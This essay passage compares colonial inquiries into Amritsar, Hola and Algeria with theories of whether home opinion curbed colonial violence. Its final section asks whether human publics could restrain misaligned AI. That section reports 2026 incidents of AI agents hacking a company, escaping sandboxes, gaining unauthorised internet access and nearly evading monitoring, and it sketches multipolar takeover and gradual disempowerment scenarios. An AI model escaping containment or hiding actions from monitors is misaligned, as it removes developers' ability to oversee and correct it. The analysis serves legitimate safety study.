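The government of India appointed the inquiry in October 1919, with Montagu's approval. Lord Hunter, a Scottish judge, chaired it, alongside four other British members and three Indian ones. A few weeks before the inquiry began hearing evidence, the Legislative Council passed an indemnity act, as Jamaica's legislature had done for Governor Eyre. Some of the council's Indian members objected that it was excusing acts that nobody had yet investigated.

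Congress boycotted the committee because the government would not release the imprisoned Punjabi leaders to take part. Congress held its own inquiry and collected statements from about 1,700 witnesses, while Hunter's committee heard mostly from officials. Dyer gave the most damaging evidence. He said he could probably have dispersed the crowd without shooting, but that people would have come back and laughed at him. Sir Chimanlal Setalvad, an Indian member of the committee, asked whether he would have used the machine guns on his armoured cars if the cars had fitted through the entrance. Dyer answered that he probably would have.

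All eight members condemned the shooting. The British majority thought Dyer had made a grave error by firing without warning and for so long, but accepted that the Punjab had been in rebellion and that martial law was justified. The Indian minority found that there had been no rebellion, and called Dyer's conduct "inhuman and un-British".

In March 1920 the army in India made Dyer resign his command and told him he would get no other post there. The British Cabinet approved this in May. In its despatch, the India Office declared that troops facing civil disorder should use the minimum force necessary, and asked the government of India to censure those responsible for the worst punishments under martial law. But it saw no useful purpose in judging other officers "with a view to penalties".

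### The votes of 1920

The Commons debated the case on 8 July. Montagu asked MPs whether they meant to hold India by "terrorism, racial humiliation and subordination, and frightfulness". Sir Edward Carson, who led the defence of Dyer, replied that the general had not had a proper trial. He warned that officers would stop acting decisively if they had to wonder what the Commons would say six months later.

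Winston Churchill, the war secretary, called the massacre "a monstrous event". He told MPs he personally thought the army should have forced Dyer to retire. But Dyer's divisional commander had approved the shooting within a day or two, O'Dwyer had agreed, and the army had then given Dyer an important command on the Afghan frontier. Churchill thought this "virtual condonation" ruled out a heavier penalty (Hansard (1920)). Superiors who knew little about the shooting had therefore protected Dyer from much of the punishment he might have faced once the facts came out.

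MPs voted twice that night, both times on motions to cut Montagu's salary. Labour, which wanted the government to go further, lost the first vote by 247 to 37. Dyer's defenders forced the second and lost by 230 to 129, with more than a third of the MPs voting on their side. Popular accounts often mistakenly give the first result as the vote against Dyer.

The Lords took the opposite view. On 20 July they voted by 129 to 86 for a motion that deplored Dyer's treatment as unjust and as a dangerous precedent "in face of rebellion" (Hansard's *Punjab Disturbances*). *The Spectator* reported approvingly that Lord Ampthill regarded Dyer's action with gratitude and admiration. Readers of the *Morning Post*, a conservative newspaper, gave Dyer about £26,000. In 1922 the British authorities settled more than 700 claims from Indian families. They paid these families, in total, less than half of what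 they had paid about a dozen Europeans, and raised the money from Indian taxpayers.

### Whether troops fired on crowds less often

Montagu told the Commons that troops or police had opened fire 37 times during the disturbances of 1919, and that the government had approved of 36 of these shootings. Troops and police continued to shoot at crowds. In Peshawar in April 1930, soldiers killed about 30 people by the official count and 200 or more by Indian counts. During the Quit India movement of 1942, a mass campaign for independence, officials reported that their forces had opened fire 538 times and killed 940 people.

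These figures suggest that firing became more common when British rule was most in danger, though there were also many more protests in 1942. But they also average fewer than two deaths per occasion. By official figures, no later shooting of a crowd in British India killed as many people as the one at Amritsar. Some officers complained that they might end up like Dyer if they fired, and would be blamed for any riot if they didn't. His disgrace probably did make officers stop shooting sooner. The reaction in India probably did too, because the government could not risk provoking it again. Many moderates had given up on British rule, and Mohandas Gandhi had launched a mass campaign of non-cooperation in 1920.

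### The camps in Kenya

In October 1952 the governor of Kenya, Sir Evelyn Baring, declared an emergency against the Mau Mau, a movement of mostly Kikuyu people who wanted back the land white settlers had taken. Mau Mau fighters killed about 2,000 people, most of them Africans. The colonial government hanged more than 1,000 people and detained an estimated 150,000, according to DW's *Colonial abuse costs Britain* (2013). The demographer John Blacker estimated that the war caused about 50,000 extra deaths, half of them among young children.

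The detention camps were meant to "rehabilitate" people by making them work and confess their Mau Mau oaths. Guards beat many of those who refused. Several people who had worked in Kenya reported abuses, and officials dismissed them or kept them quiet:

- Arthur Young, a senior London policeman sent out to run Kenya's police, resigned at the end of 1954 because Baring would not act against abuses by the security forces. The government refused to publish his resignation letter.
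- Eileen Fletcher, a Quaker who had worked in the camps, wrote in 1956 that girls as young as 11 were serving life sentences. Alan Lennox-Boyd, the colonial secretary, disputed their ages.
- Detainees smuggled out letters describing beatings, which officials tended to treat as Mau Mau propaganda.

Labour MPs asked for an independent inquiry in February 1959, and the Conservative majority refused. About a week later, guards at Hola, a remote camp in eastern Kenya, clubbed eleven detainees to death.

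### Hola

By then officials had released most of the detainees, and Hola held about 500 men they considered the most stubborn. John Cowan, a senior prisons officer, drew up a plan to make some of them work. In Hansard's *Hola Detention Camp*, an MP told the Commons that the camp's commandant, Michael Sullivan, understood that if a man refused to go to the site, guards were to manhandle him there and make him work. On 3 March the guards took 88 men out under this plan. Eleven died, and the other 77 were badly injured.

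The Kenyan government announced that the men had died after drinking from a water cart. Doctors found that they had died of beatings, and a magistrate confirmed this at an inquest in May. The attorney-general said he could not prosecute anyone because the evidence did not show who had struck the fatal blows.

A disciplinary inquiry looked only at Sullivan and his deputy (Hansard (1959)). Lennox-Boyd received its report on 1 July but did not publish it until 23 July, shortly before Parliament's summer break. Sullivan had to retire but kept his gratuity, his deputy was cleared, and the commissioner of prisons retired early. Cowan had received an honour from the Queen in June.

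Labour forced another debate, which began after ten at night on 27 July (Hansard 1959). Enoch Powell, a Conservative later notorious for his speeches against immigration, argued that people well above the commandant were to blame. He rejected the idea that the men's deaths mattered less because of who they were, and told MPs that Britain could not apply lower standards in Africa than at home. The New Statesman reprinted the speech in *Enoch Powell, 1959* (2010).

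The Conservatives still won the October election with a larger majority. Lennox-Boyd's successor, Iain Macleod, soon ended the emergency and released most of the remaining detainees. At a conference in January 1960 he accepted that Africans would form the majority in Kenya's legislature. Macleod later wrote that Hola had convinced him that Britain could no longer govern Africa by the old methods. Ministers also feared a long colonial war like France's in Algeria. The scandal probably led the camps to close sooner, but it came too late to help most of the people who had been held in them.

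### The hidden files and the settlement of 2013

Before Kenya became independent in 1963, officials sent about 1,500 files to Britain, where they joined the secret archive at Hanslope Park. The Foreign Office admitted having them in 2011, after five elderly Kenyans had sued the government and a historian helping them had shown that papers were missing. One of the five, Wambugu Wa Nyingi, had survived the beatings at Hola. The files showed that senior officials had discussed how far guards could go in beating detainees. In 1957 Kenya's attorney-general, Eric Griffith-Jones, advised Baring on the limits and added that if the government was going to sin, "we must sin quietly".

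The High Court ruled in 2012 that three of the five cases could go to trial. The government appealed, then settled in June 2013. Hague's *Statement to Parliament on settlement of Mau Mau claims* says the settlement covered 5,228 claimants and cost £19.9 million, including legal costs. History News Network's *Mau Mau uprising* puts the claimants' share at £13.9 million, or about £2,700 each.

William Hague, then the foreign secretary, expressed sincere regret for the torture but denied that the British government was liable. He argued that courts could not settle such old claims fairly because witnesses were no longer available. This was a reasonable point, but the government had helped cause the delay by hiding its files. The Independent reported at the time that more than 8,000 other Kenyans had signed up with a different law firm. In 2018 a judge rejected a much larger group claim, mainly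 because too much time had passed.

### Torture and conscription in Algeria

France governed Algeria as part of its own territory, and about a million European settlers lived there. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began a war for independence in November 1954. In March 1955 a French official, Roger Wuillaume, reported that the police were torturing suspects with beatings, water and electricity. He proposed allowing some of the water and electrical methods under supervision. The government did not adopt his proposal, but the torture continued.

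In January 1957 the French government gave General Jacques Massu's paratroopers police powers in Algiers, where the FLN was bombing cafés. Paul Teitgen, a senior police official there, saw prisoners with marks of the same torture he had suffered under the Nazis. By his count, about 3,000 people disappeared after their arrest, and he resigned.

The French public had a stake in the war in Algeria because more than a million conscripts and recalled reservists served there, and about 25,000 French soldiers died. British conscripts had served in Kenya too, but the Mau Mau killed fewer than 100 Europeans, so few British families had the same reason to object. French conscripts also brought back evidence of torture and killing, and in 1957 campaigners published their accounts in a pamphlet called *Des rappelés témoignent* ("Recalled Soldiers Testify"). Early the next year Henri Alleg, a communist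 newspaper editor, published *La Question*, an account of his torture by paratroopers that he had smuggled out of prison in pieces. It sold 60,000 copies in two weeks before the government seized it.

In the spring of 1957, the prime minister, Guy Mollet, responded to the criticism by appointing a commission to safeguard individual rights. Its members could visit prisons and ask questions but could not punish anyone. One of them, a former colonial governor named Robert Delavignette, learned that dozens of prisoners had suffocated after soldiers locked them in wine vats. He and two others resigned. The government did not publish the commission's report, so *Le Monde* printed it that December. A new commission under President Charles de Gaulle received hundreds of complaints but also achieved little.

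None of this ended the torture, which continued until the last months of the war. French public opinion probably did more to end the war itself. In January 1961, 75 per cent of voters supported self-determination for Algeria. When four retired generals tried to seize power that April to keep Algeria French, many conscripts heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios and refused to follow them. This fits Merom's theory of how democracies lose small wars, but many French voters seem to have been more worried about their sons than about Algerian prisoners.

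In March 1962, days after the ceasefire agreement, the French government granted one amnesty for FLN crimes and another for acts committed by its own forces while "maintaining order". Later laws extended these amnesties, and by 1968 they covered all offences connected with the war. In 2001 General Paul Aussaresses admitted in a memoir that he had tortured and killed prisoners in 1957. The courts could not try him for those crimes, so they fined him €7,500 for justifying them.

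### Who investigated and who was punished

| | Who appointed the inquiry | Main witnesses | Heaviest known sanction for an official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amritsar | Government of India | Officers and officials | Loss of command, with no further post in India |
| Hola | Government of Kenya | Prison staff and detainees | Retirement, with gratuity |
| Algeria | French government | Prisoners and officials | None that outlasted the amnesties |

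Although these governments chose their own investigators, the investigators mostly confirmed the main charges, even at Amritsar, where few people from the victims' side testified. But the investigators had no power to punish anyone, and the governments that did had approved or tolerated the policies under investigation. A trial of Dyer would have raised the question of why his superiors had congratulated him, and a trial of Sullivan would have brought scrutiny to Cowan and the ministry.

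People outside the government, or critical of it, could be punished more harshly. A French court sentenced Alleg to ten years in prison, and the army gave General Jacques de Bollardière 60 days' detention in a fortress for publicly supporting a critic of its methods. In 1960 the authorities in Kenya hanged Peter Poole, a white engineer, for shooting an African servant who had thrown stones at one of his dogs. Like the stockmen hanged for the Myall Creek murders, Poole held no office, and his conviction did not implicate any official.

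## How often opinion at home curbed the violence

Between the friars' protests in Spanish America and the end of the Algerian war, critics in the colonising countries took up at least sixteen cases of violence documented well enough to compare. The table scores each case on the same four tests. "Disputed" means that historians disagree or that the evidence is too thin to decide. A fall in violence does not count if it came only because a war had ended, since otherwise almost every war would look like a success for its critics. The table lists the heaviest penalty anyone suffered for the violence itself in each case, so it omits Gonzalo Pizarro, whom Spain executed for rebellion.

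| Case | Rules changed | Heaviest penalty | Violence fell | Campaign was a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish America, 1511–73 | yes | none | disputed | disputed |
| Bengal, 1772–95 | yes | none | disputed | disputed |
| Slave trade and slavery, 1787–1867 | yes | one planter hanged | yes | yes |
| Xhosa land, 1835–47 | yes | governor dismissed | disputed | disputed |
| Australian frontier, 1837–97 | yes | seven stockmen hanged | no | no |
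| India, 1857–58 | no | none | no | no |
| Jamaica, 1865–70 | yes | governor lost his post | disputed | disputed |
| Philippines, 1899–1902 | no | general forced to retire | no | no |
| South African camps (white inmates), 1901–02 | yes | none | yes | disputed |
| German South West Africa, 1904–07 | yes | none | disputed | disputed |
| Congo under Leopold and Belgium, 1890–1913 | yes | junior agents convicted | yes | disputed |
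| French Congo, 1905–25 | yes | two officials sentenced to prison | no | no |
| Putumayo, 1909–13 | yes | managers dismissed | yes | disputed |
| Amritsar, 1919–20 | yes | general lost his command | disputed | disputed |
| Kenya, 1952–60 | yes | commandant made to retire | yes | disputed |
| Algeria, 1955–62 | no | none | no | no |

Governments changed the rules in 13 of the 16 cases. (India is a "no" because Canning ordered clemency without prompting from home.) In ten cases somebody lost a post or suffered worse, but courts passed criminal sentences in only four, and never on anyone as senior as a governor or a general. No entries in these two columns are disputed, though the first count falls to 12 without the French reform of 1910, which had little effect in practice.

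Violence clearly fell in five cases. Six more are disputed, so the true number is between five and eleven. The campaign was clearly a cause in only one case, the British campaign against the slave trade and slavery. Its role is disputed in ten others, so the number of cases where a campaign helped reduce violence is between one and eleven.

Those ranges are too wide to be very useful. In five of the ten disputed cases, the evidence suggests, at least weakly, that the campaigners helped: the South African camps, the Congo, the Putumayo, Amritsar and Kenya. Adding these to the campaign against slavery gives six successes in sixteen cases. But in those five, the critics mostly sped up or added to a decline that also had other causes, such as a fading epidemic or the loss of the rubber vines.

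Six in sixteen is not a reliable general success rate. The table gives the eleven men whom guards killed at Hola the same weight as the more than 800,000 people Parliament freed from slavery. The critics were mainly British in eleven of the sixteen cases, partly because Parliament printed so much evidence, and the table includes no cases from the Dutch, Portuguese, Italian or Japanese empires.

### The violence that left no campaign

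A list of campaigns can only include violence that somebody reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred officials consider a massacre and forty hold back because they fear exposure. Of the sixty who go ahead, fifty hide what they did and ten cause a scandal. In six of the ten scandals, the violence then falls. A historian who studied only the scandals would conclude that public opinion reduces violence 60 per cent of the time. That figure leaves out the fifty hidden massacres, which opinion at home did nothing to stop, and the forty that fear of exposure prevented. The historian also couldn't tell from the scandals whether any officials had held back.

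Historians can partly reduce this problem by starting from the violence instead of the campaigns, as the University of Newcastle's map of the Australian frontier does. Only one of the 438 massacres in its final version, Myall Creek, led to hangings, so a list of famous trials would leave out nearly all of them. But the map cannot show killings that settlers successfully hid or were deterred from committing.

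Nobody seems to have compiled anything similar for a whole empire, or a systematic list of colonial inquiries and their results. MacDonald (2023), in *Civilized Barbarism*, complains that most studies of violence against civilians in wartime cover only wars between states or civil wars. The general theories therefore rest on a few chosen cases or on data about a different kind of war.

### Victims who find allies abroad

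In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink describe a "boomerang" pattern. People whose own government ignores them pass information to allies abroad, who get outside governments or international bodies to press that government to change. In most colonial cases, the allies lived in the country doing the harm. This gave them more influence over the people responsible, but they also had to accuse their own soldiers and relatives.

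Their evidence comes from case studies, including the British and American campaigns against slavery and modern campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. They found that campaigns did best when they concerned bodily harm to vulnerable people and could easily trace it to someone responsible. The campaigns over severed hands in the Congo and the captives on the *Brookes* fit this pattern. It also helps explain why campaigners had more trouble with the loss of land, which often happened through thousands of leases and fences. Germany stopped the shooting of Herero who surrendered, but met much less protest when it then took Herero land by decree.

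The strongest objection to the boomerang model is that Keck and Sikkink chose campaigns that existed, so their cases cannot show how often victims looked for allies and found none. Clifford Bob argues in *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005) that groups compete for the attention of foreign organisations, which tend to choose causes that suit their own needs. No organisation took up George Washington Williams's letter about the Congo in 1890, and in 1902 Chamberlain did not grant the Aborigines' Protection Society the inquiry it wanted into South Africa's Black camps. The model describes well how help arrived when it did, but it is not a good way to predict who would get it.

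### Whether voters make wars less brutal

Merom argues that democracies lose small wars because of opposition at home. His main cases are Algeria and Lebanon, with Vietnam as a further example, and the democracy failed in all three. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, objects that such studies overwhelmingly examine only democracies, so they can't show that other states do any better. He compared democracies with other states in insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and found no link between democracy and defeat. Zhukov, in *Evaluating Success in Counterinsurgency, 1804-2000*, studied almost 200 insurgencies and found that democracies were more likely to succeed, although the type of government was not always the best predictor.

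This is a serious problem for Merom's claim about defeat, but less of one for the idea that voters restrain brutality, because both later studies measure who won. Britain won in South Africa after the public had pressed it to keep more of the camps' inmates alive, and the United States won in the Philippines without much pressure of that kind, but a dataset of victories and defeats records both wars the same way.

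Voters may also make a war more brutal. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes argues that governments attack civilians mainly when they are desperate to avoid defeat or save their own soldiers' lives, or when they want to annex land and see the people living there as a threat. He finds that democracies have been especially likely to target civilians when desperate, plausibly because leaders who need their citizens' consent are anxious to keep their own casualties down and win quickly. Merom, by contrast, thinks this dependence on citizens restrains an army.

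Downes's data cover 100 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with low, medium and high estimates of civilian deaths, according to Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009). His *Democracy and Civilian Fatalities in Interstate Wars* (2007), which covers the wars since 1900, found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. Downes cites Britain's First World War blockade, which was meant to starve Germany, as an example of desperation.

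Other researchers do not find the same pattern. *Covenants Without the Sword*, a statistical study of the same period, found no evidence that a state's type of government explains how much it targets civilians. It also found that signing the Hague or Geneva Conventions did not make a state less likely to kill civilians intentionally. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War*, nobody knows the civilian losses of the First World War even to the nearest million. A cut-off of 50,000 deaths may therefore misclassify some states.

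The bigger difficulty is that Downes leaves out colonial wars. MacDonald argues that these wars gave armies distinct incentives to harm civilians. Their opponents avoided battle, so soldiers burned crops and villages. Officers who thought their opponents racially inferior found it easier to justify punishing whole communities, and colonial governments often had too little authority to rule effectively by other means. A democracy's army would have faced these incentives as much as a monarchy's. The desire for land, one of Downes's explanations, still fits the Australian frontier well, and desperation, his other explanation, perhaps fits the farm burning in South Africa. Neither explains Hola, because Britain had already beaten the Mau Mau and wanted no new territory.

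Other researchers have studied whether democracies fought colonial wars more often than other states. In *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace*, Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen (2003) compared the two groups over three periods, which they call colonial, imperialist and postcolonial. Democracies seemed to fight more of these wars, but the relationship disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. After the Second World War, democracies fought fewer than other states did. The researchers suspect that changing views of non-European peoples had something to do with this.

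*Letting Go Without a Fight* reaches a similar conclusion about the end of empire. It finds that democratic imperial states were significantly less likely to go to war with colonies that were becoming independent, but it attributes this mainly to institutional limits on the executive and gives little weight to mass politics. If that is right, cabinets held back mainly because parliaments and laws could stop them, rather than because the public objected.

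The strongest objection is that these studies count wars, and such counts usually leave out conflicts with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths. Amritsar, Morant Bay, Hola and every massacre on the Australian map fall below that threshold. Public opinion could make soldiers kill fewer people without preventing any wars, and a count of wars would miss that effect. The finding for the period after 1945 also depends on a small number of states, because few empires were left.

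### Settlers who govern themselves

Mann argues in *The Dark Side of Democracy* that "the more settlers controlled colonial institutions, the more murderous the cleansing." He calls this the most direct relationship he has found between democratic regimes and mass murder. He also says that very few democracies have committed murderous cleansing, and that well-established ones are less likely to do so than authoritarian states. His evidence comes from historical case studies. The chapter *Genocidal Democracies in the New World* describes settlers who tolerated one another's parties and class interests but agreed that "natives" were not part of the people.

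The Australian data allow a rough test because the colonies gained self-government at different times. The figures below come from the University of Newcastle's *Statistics*, which uses present-day borders and a slightly earlier total of 426 massacres. The figures include 13 massacres of colonists.

| | Settlers' own government from | Massacres to 1859 | 1860–89 | 1890–1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
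| Tasmania | 1855–56 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Victoria | 1855–56 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| New South Wales | 1855–56 | 64 | 3 | 2 |
| South Australia | 1855–56 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Queensland | 1859 | 38 | 75 | 5 |
| Western Australia | 1890 | 10 | 10 | 33 |
| Northern Territory | none of its own | 2 | 37 | 52 |

Nearly half the massacres took place before 1860, mostly under governors who answered to London. The worst decade was the 1840s, with 87. In Tasmania, Victoria and New South Wales the massacres had almost stopped soon after settlers gained their own parliaments, probably because they had already taken most of the land. The timing of the massacres follows the moving frontier more closely than the dates of self-government.

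Western Australia fits Mann's argument better. Massacres there rose from 6 in the 1880s to 20 in the 1890s, after the colony became self-governing, but colonists were also pushing into the Kimberley region in those years. Across Australia, the average number of people killed in each massacre rose from 21 before 1860 to 27 afterwards, according to the final count. The loss of London's supervision might explain that rise, but the breech-loading rifles that became widely available at the same time might explain it equally well. A fair test would need the number of killings per settler arriving on new land, and nobody has reliable figures for that.

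Mann could answer that settlers controlled the frontier long before they had a parliament, since they sat on the juries and often had no police nearby. That is reasonable, and it fits the first verdict in the Myall Creek case. But testing it requires a measure of settlers' control that doesn't depend on how much violence they got away with. Mann also says that a regime carrying out murderous cleansing is never democratic, because that would be a contradiction in terms. This makes it harder to think of a case that would count against him. *Demo-skepticism and genocide*, an article assessing the theory, reports that scholars broadly accept a link between genocide and modernity but that the link with democracy is more controversial.

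German South West Africa and the Congo Free State are the clearest counterexamples to the rule that distant rulers were gentler than settlers. A general appointed by the Kaiser replaced a governor who wanted to negotiate with the Herero, and Leopold's Congo had hardly any settlers. Mann's argument works best where newcomers wanted land without the people on it, whereas the rubber companies wanted the people as workers. The campaigners of 1837 were right to fear self-government for settlers, which was one route to mass killing, but a king with absolute power over a colony could do at least as much harm.

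### What the successes had in common

Violence clearly fell in five of the sixteen cases and clearly did not in another five. Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of several conditions by counting, so it is better to compare pairs of cases that were alike in most other ways.

The home government's control over the people carrying out the violence mattered most in the settler colonies, where London lost that control once settlers had their own parliaments. But control was not enough by itself, since the American government had it in the Philippines and made little use of it to curb the violence.

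Critics were much more likely to succeed when they offered an alternative that required little sacrifice, as they did over the South African camps and, once the rubber vines were nearly gone, in the Congo. In the Philippines, critics mostly wanted the United States to give up the islands, and in Algeria they wanted the army to stop using a method its officers thought was winning the battle for Algiers. The campaign against slavery is the main exception, if Kaufmann and Pape are even roughly right about what it cost Britain. Even then, Parliament compensated the slave owners, and the campaign had the support of a bloc of voters that governments needed in close elections.

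All five successes had witnesses whom doubters found hard to dismiss. The most persuasive usually shared the doubters' loyalties, as Millicent Fawcett and Leopold's own commissioners did. Brazza was an equally good witness, but the French government suppressed his report. A witness was useful only if someone outside the government could publish the evidence. Even published evidence could fail to curb the violence, as Henri Alleg's book on Algeria did.

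The contrast between the white and Black camps in South Africa is the best evidence that sympathy for the victims mattered. But it did not have to be widespread. After Hola, a few members of parliament and a minister who had changed his mind were enough, because the policy was already hard to defend.

A rival power that gained from exposing abuses could apply pressure when people at home did not. Britain pressed Belgium over its Congo much harder than it pressed France over its own, and forced rubber collection lasted longer in the French colony. Rival powers were less useful elsewhere. In the Putumayo, for example, Britain had leverage because the company needed money from London. Rivals also acted when it suited them, and Britain took little interest in the Herero survivors' testimony until it was at war with Germany.

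## Whether human publics could restrain AI systems

Critics in Britain had little power over self-governing settler colonies, and humans could end up in a similar position with AI. This could happen if several very capable systems ran much of the economy and the armed forces, all of them were misaligned, and none was strong enough to dominate the rest, which researchers call a multipolar scenario. One system might be trying to gain computing power, another to win contracts for the factories it manages, and another to finish a vast scientific project. Even without hostility toward people, each could advance its goal by taking land, water or electricity that people depend on, much as sheep farmers took land in Victoria. Whether an outcry would restrain the systems depends on whom it could reach and what they still needed from people.

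### Who would be the public

AI developers and governments have roughly the role the metropole had, because they can shut a system down or retrain it. The AI system corresponds to the colonial agent on the spot, and its supervisors learn what it did mostly from records. The home public corresponds to the voters, customers, employees and investors whom the developers and governments need. Someone who objects to what a system does has to work through a company or a ministry, as the Quakers had to work through the Colonial Office.

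| | Colony under London's control | AI system its makers can shut down | AI system beyond recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can give orders | Ministers | Developers and governments | Nobody outside the system |
| Who acts | Governors, soldiers, companies | The AI system | The AI system |
| Whose support matters | Voters and others in Britain | Voters, customers, staff, investors | Anyone the system still needs |
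| Who gets hurt | Colonised people | Some or all humans | Some or all humans |

Makers could lose the ability to recall an AI system if it copied itself to computers they do not control. They could also lose it less noticeably, if a country came to rely on the system so heavily that switching it off would cause a disaster. Such a system would resemble a settler colony with responsible government. Britain gave up control of those colonies partly because keeping it would have been expensive, and a government might give up control of an AI system for the same reason.

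The comparison is weakest in the last row of the table. In the AI case humans would be both the public and the victims, which no colonial home public was. The men who signed the petitions of 1792 were in no danger of being enslaved themselves. People threatened by an AI system would care without campaigners having to persuade them. But a colonial public kept its votes and money while the colony suffered, so it could take up a cause years late and still do some good. People losing their own land and income would have less to campaign with as the harm grew.

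An AI system could also ruin people in one country while making another country richer. The richer public might cheer, as crowds did in 1900, or just enjoy the cheap goods, as buyers of slave-grown sugar did.

### What opinion has moved so far

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026) writes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the employees wanted the American government to be able to slow AI down if necessary.

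OpenAI then slowed its own work twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after another model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, after the company tightened security and restricted internet access.

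On 29 September President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the one-page document calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up problems. None of this is enforceable. But *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

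Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its own delay on 30 November, putting off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models and to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to build its successor. He had argued in September that the industry must improve its models more slowly (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Hours after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities (The Business Times, *'Beyond our control'*).

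The public certainly wanted something like this:

- In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, as Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported.
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards.

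It is harder to show that opinion caused the pauses. OpenAI had strong reasons to fix a system that kept getting out. Outside opinion may have mattered more at Anthropic, since The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". He has described one way that outside opinion reaches companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as saying that he asks recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those firms become much more interested in the practice. The blogger worries that candidates might name a practice just to fit in, and Amodei is defending his own strategy, but his account of companies changing their behaviour because they need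 skilled people is believable.

The companies have given up little so far. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller internal research continued during the delay, and the Bulgarian news site Actualno.com noted that both companies had kept releasing their most advanced models. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) contrasts this position with a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban AI too powerful to control. Colonial governments, too, usually gave way when they had little to lose from the critics' alternative.

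Voters have more direct power over data centres, which need land and electricity. Most local measures to restrict them passed in the November midterm elections, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Twenty-one of those measures were in Ohio, and some only changed zoning or approval rules. The industry can also build elsewhere, and Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) attributes the backlash more to electricity bills than to fear of AI. It also cites The Intercept's finding that the two largest networks of pro-AI campaign funds spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stopped once the public mood was clear. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to one of them. So politicians and donors noticed the public's mood, although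 polls suggested that few voters ranked AI among the issues that decided their vote.

No federal law had followed by early December. In mid-September PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings were running into political intransigence in Washington. The Business Times reported that the Democrats' midterm victories have made a law more likely. But in June Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) warned that AI could advance enormously in the several years Congress can take to act. London learned of Napier's conquest of Sind only after it was complete, whereas news about AI arrives quickly and the delay is in passing laws.

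### A company that listens and a system that listens

This evidence is all about companies and governments. When OpenAI paused, its agents stopped because the company stopped running them, much as a colonial secretary might recall a governor. Nobody has shown that an AI system held back because it learned that the public objected.

A company can recall its AI systems only if it can see what they are doing and they cannot evade its controls. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The company said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting training,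 OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The company told The Tribune that the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, but no route that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

Those agents were following instructions, so the exercise measured what they could do and not what they were inclined to do. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That activity is better evidence of their inclinations, but it does not show whether a public protest would have stopped them.

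### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known reason to doubt that human opinion will keep its power. It argues that states and markets serve people partly because they need people to function. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Competition for educated workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who might refuse an order to shoot. This resembles Merom's instrumental dependence, extended from small wars to everything a state does.

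AI could weaken each of these needs. If machines produce most of the wealth, the state can fund itself by taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil-rich states, which need little tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Automated security forces would not refuse orders, and could detect a protest before it began. People might at first grow richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worst case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid humans for land and energy until people struggled to meet basic needs. Government payments could postpone this, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

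All of this could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked. Misalignment would make it worse, because there might then be no owner left to take pity on anyone.

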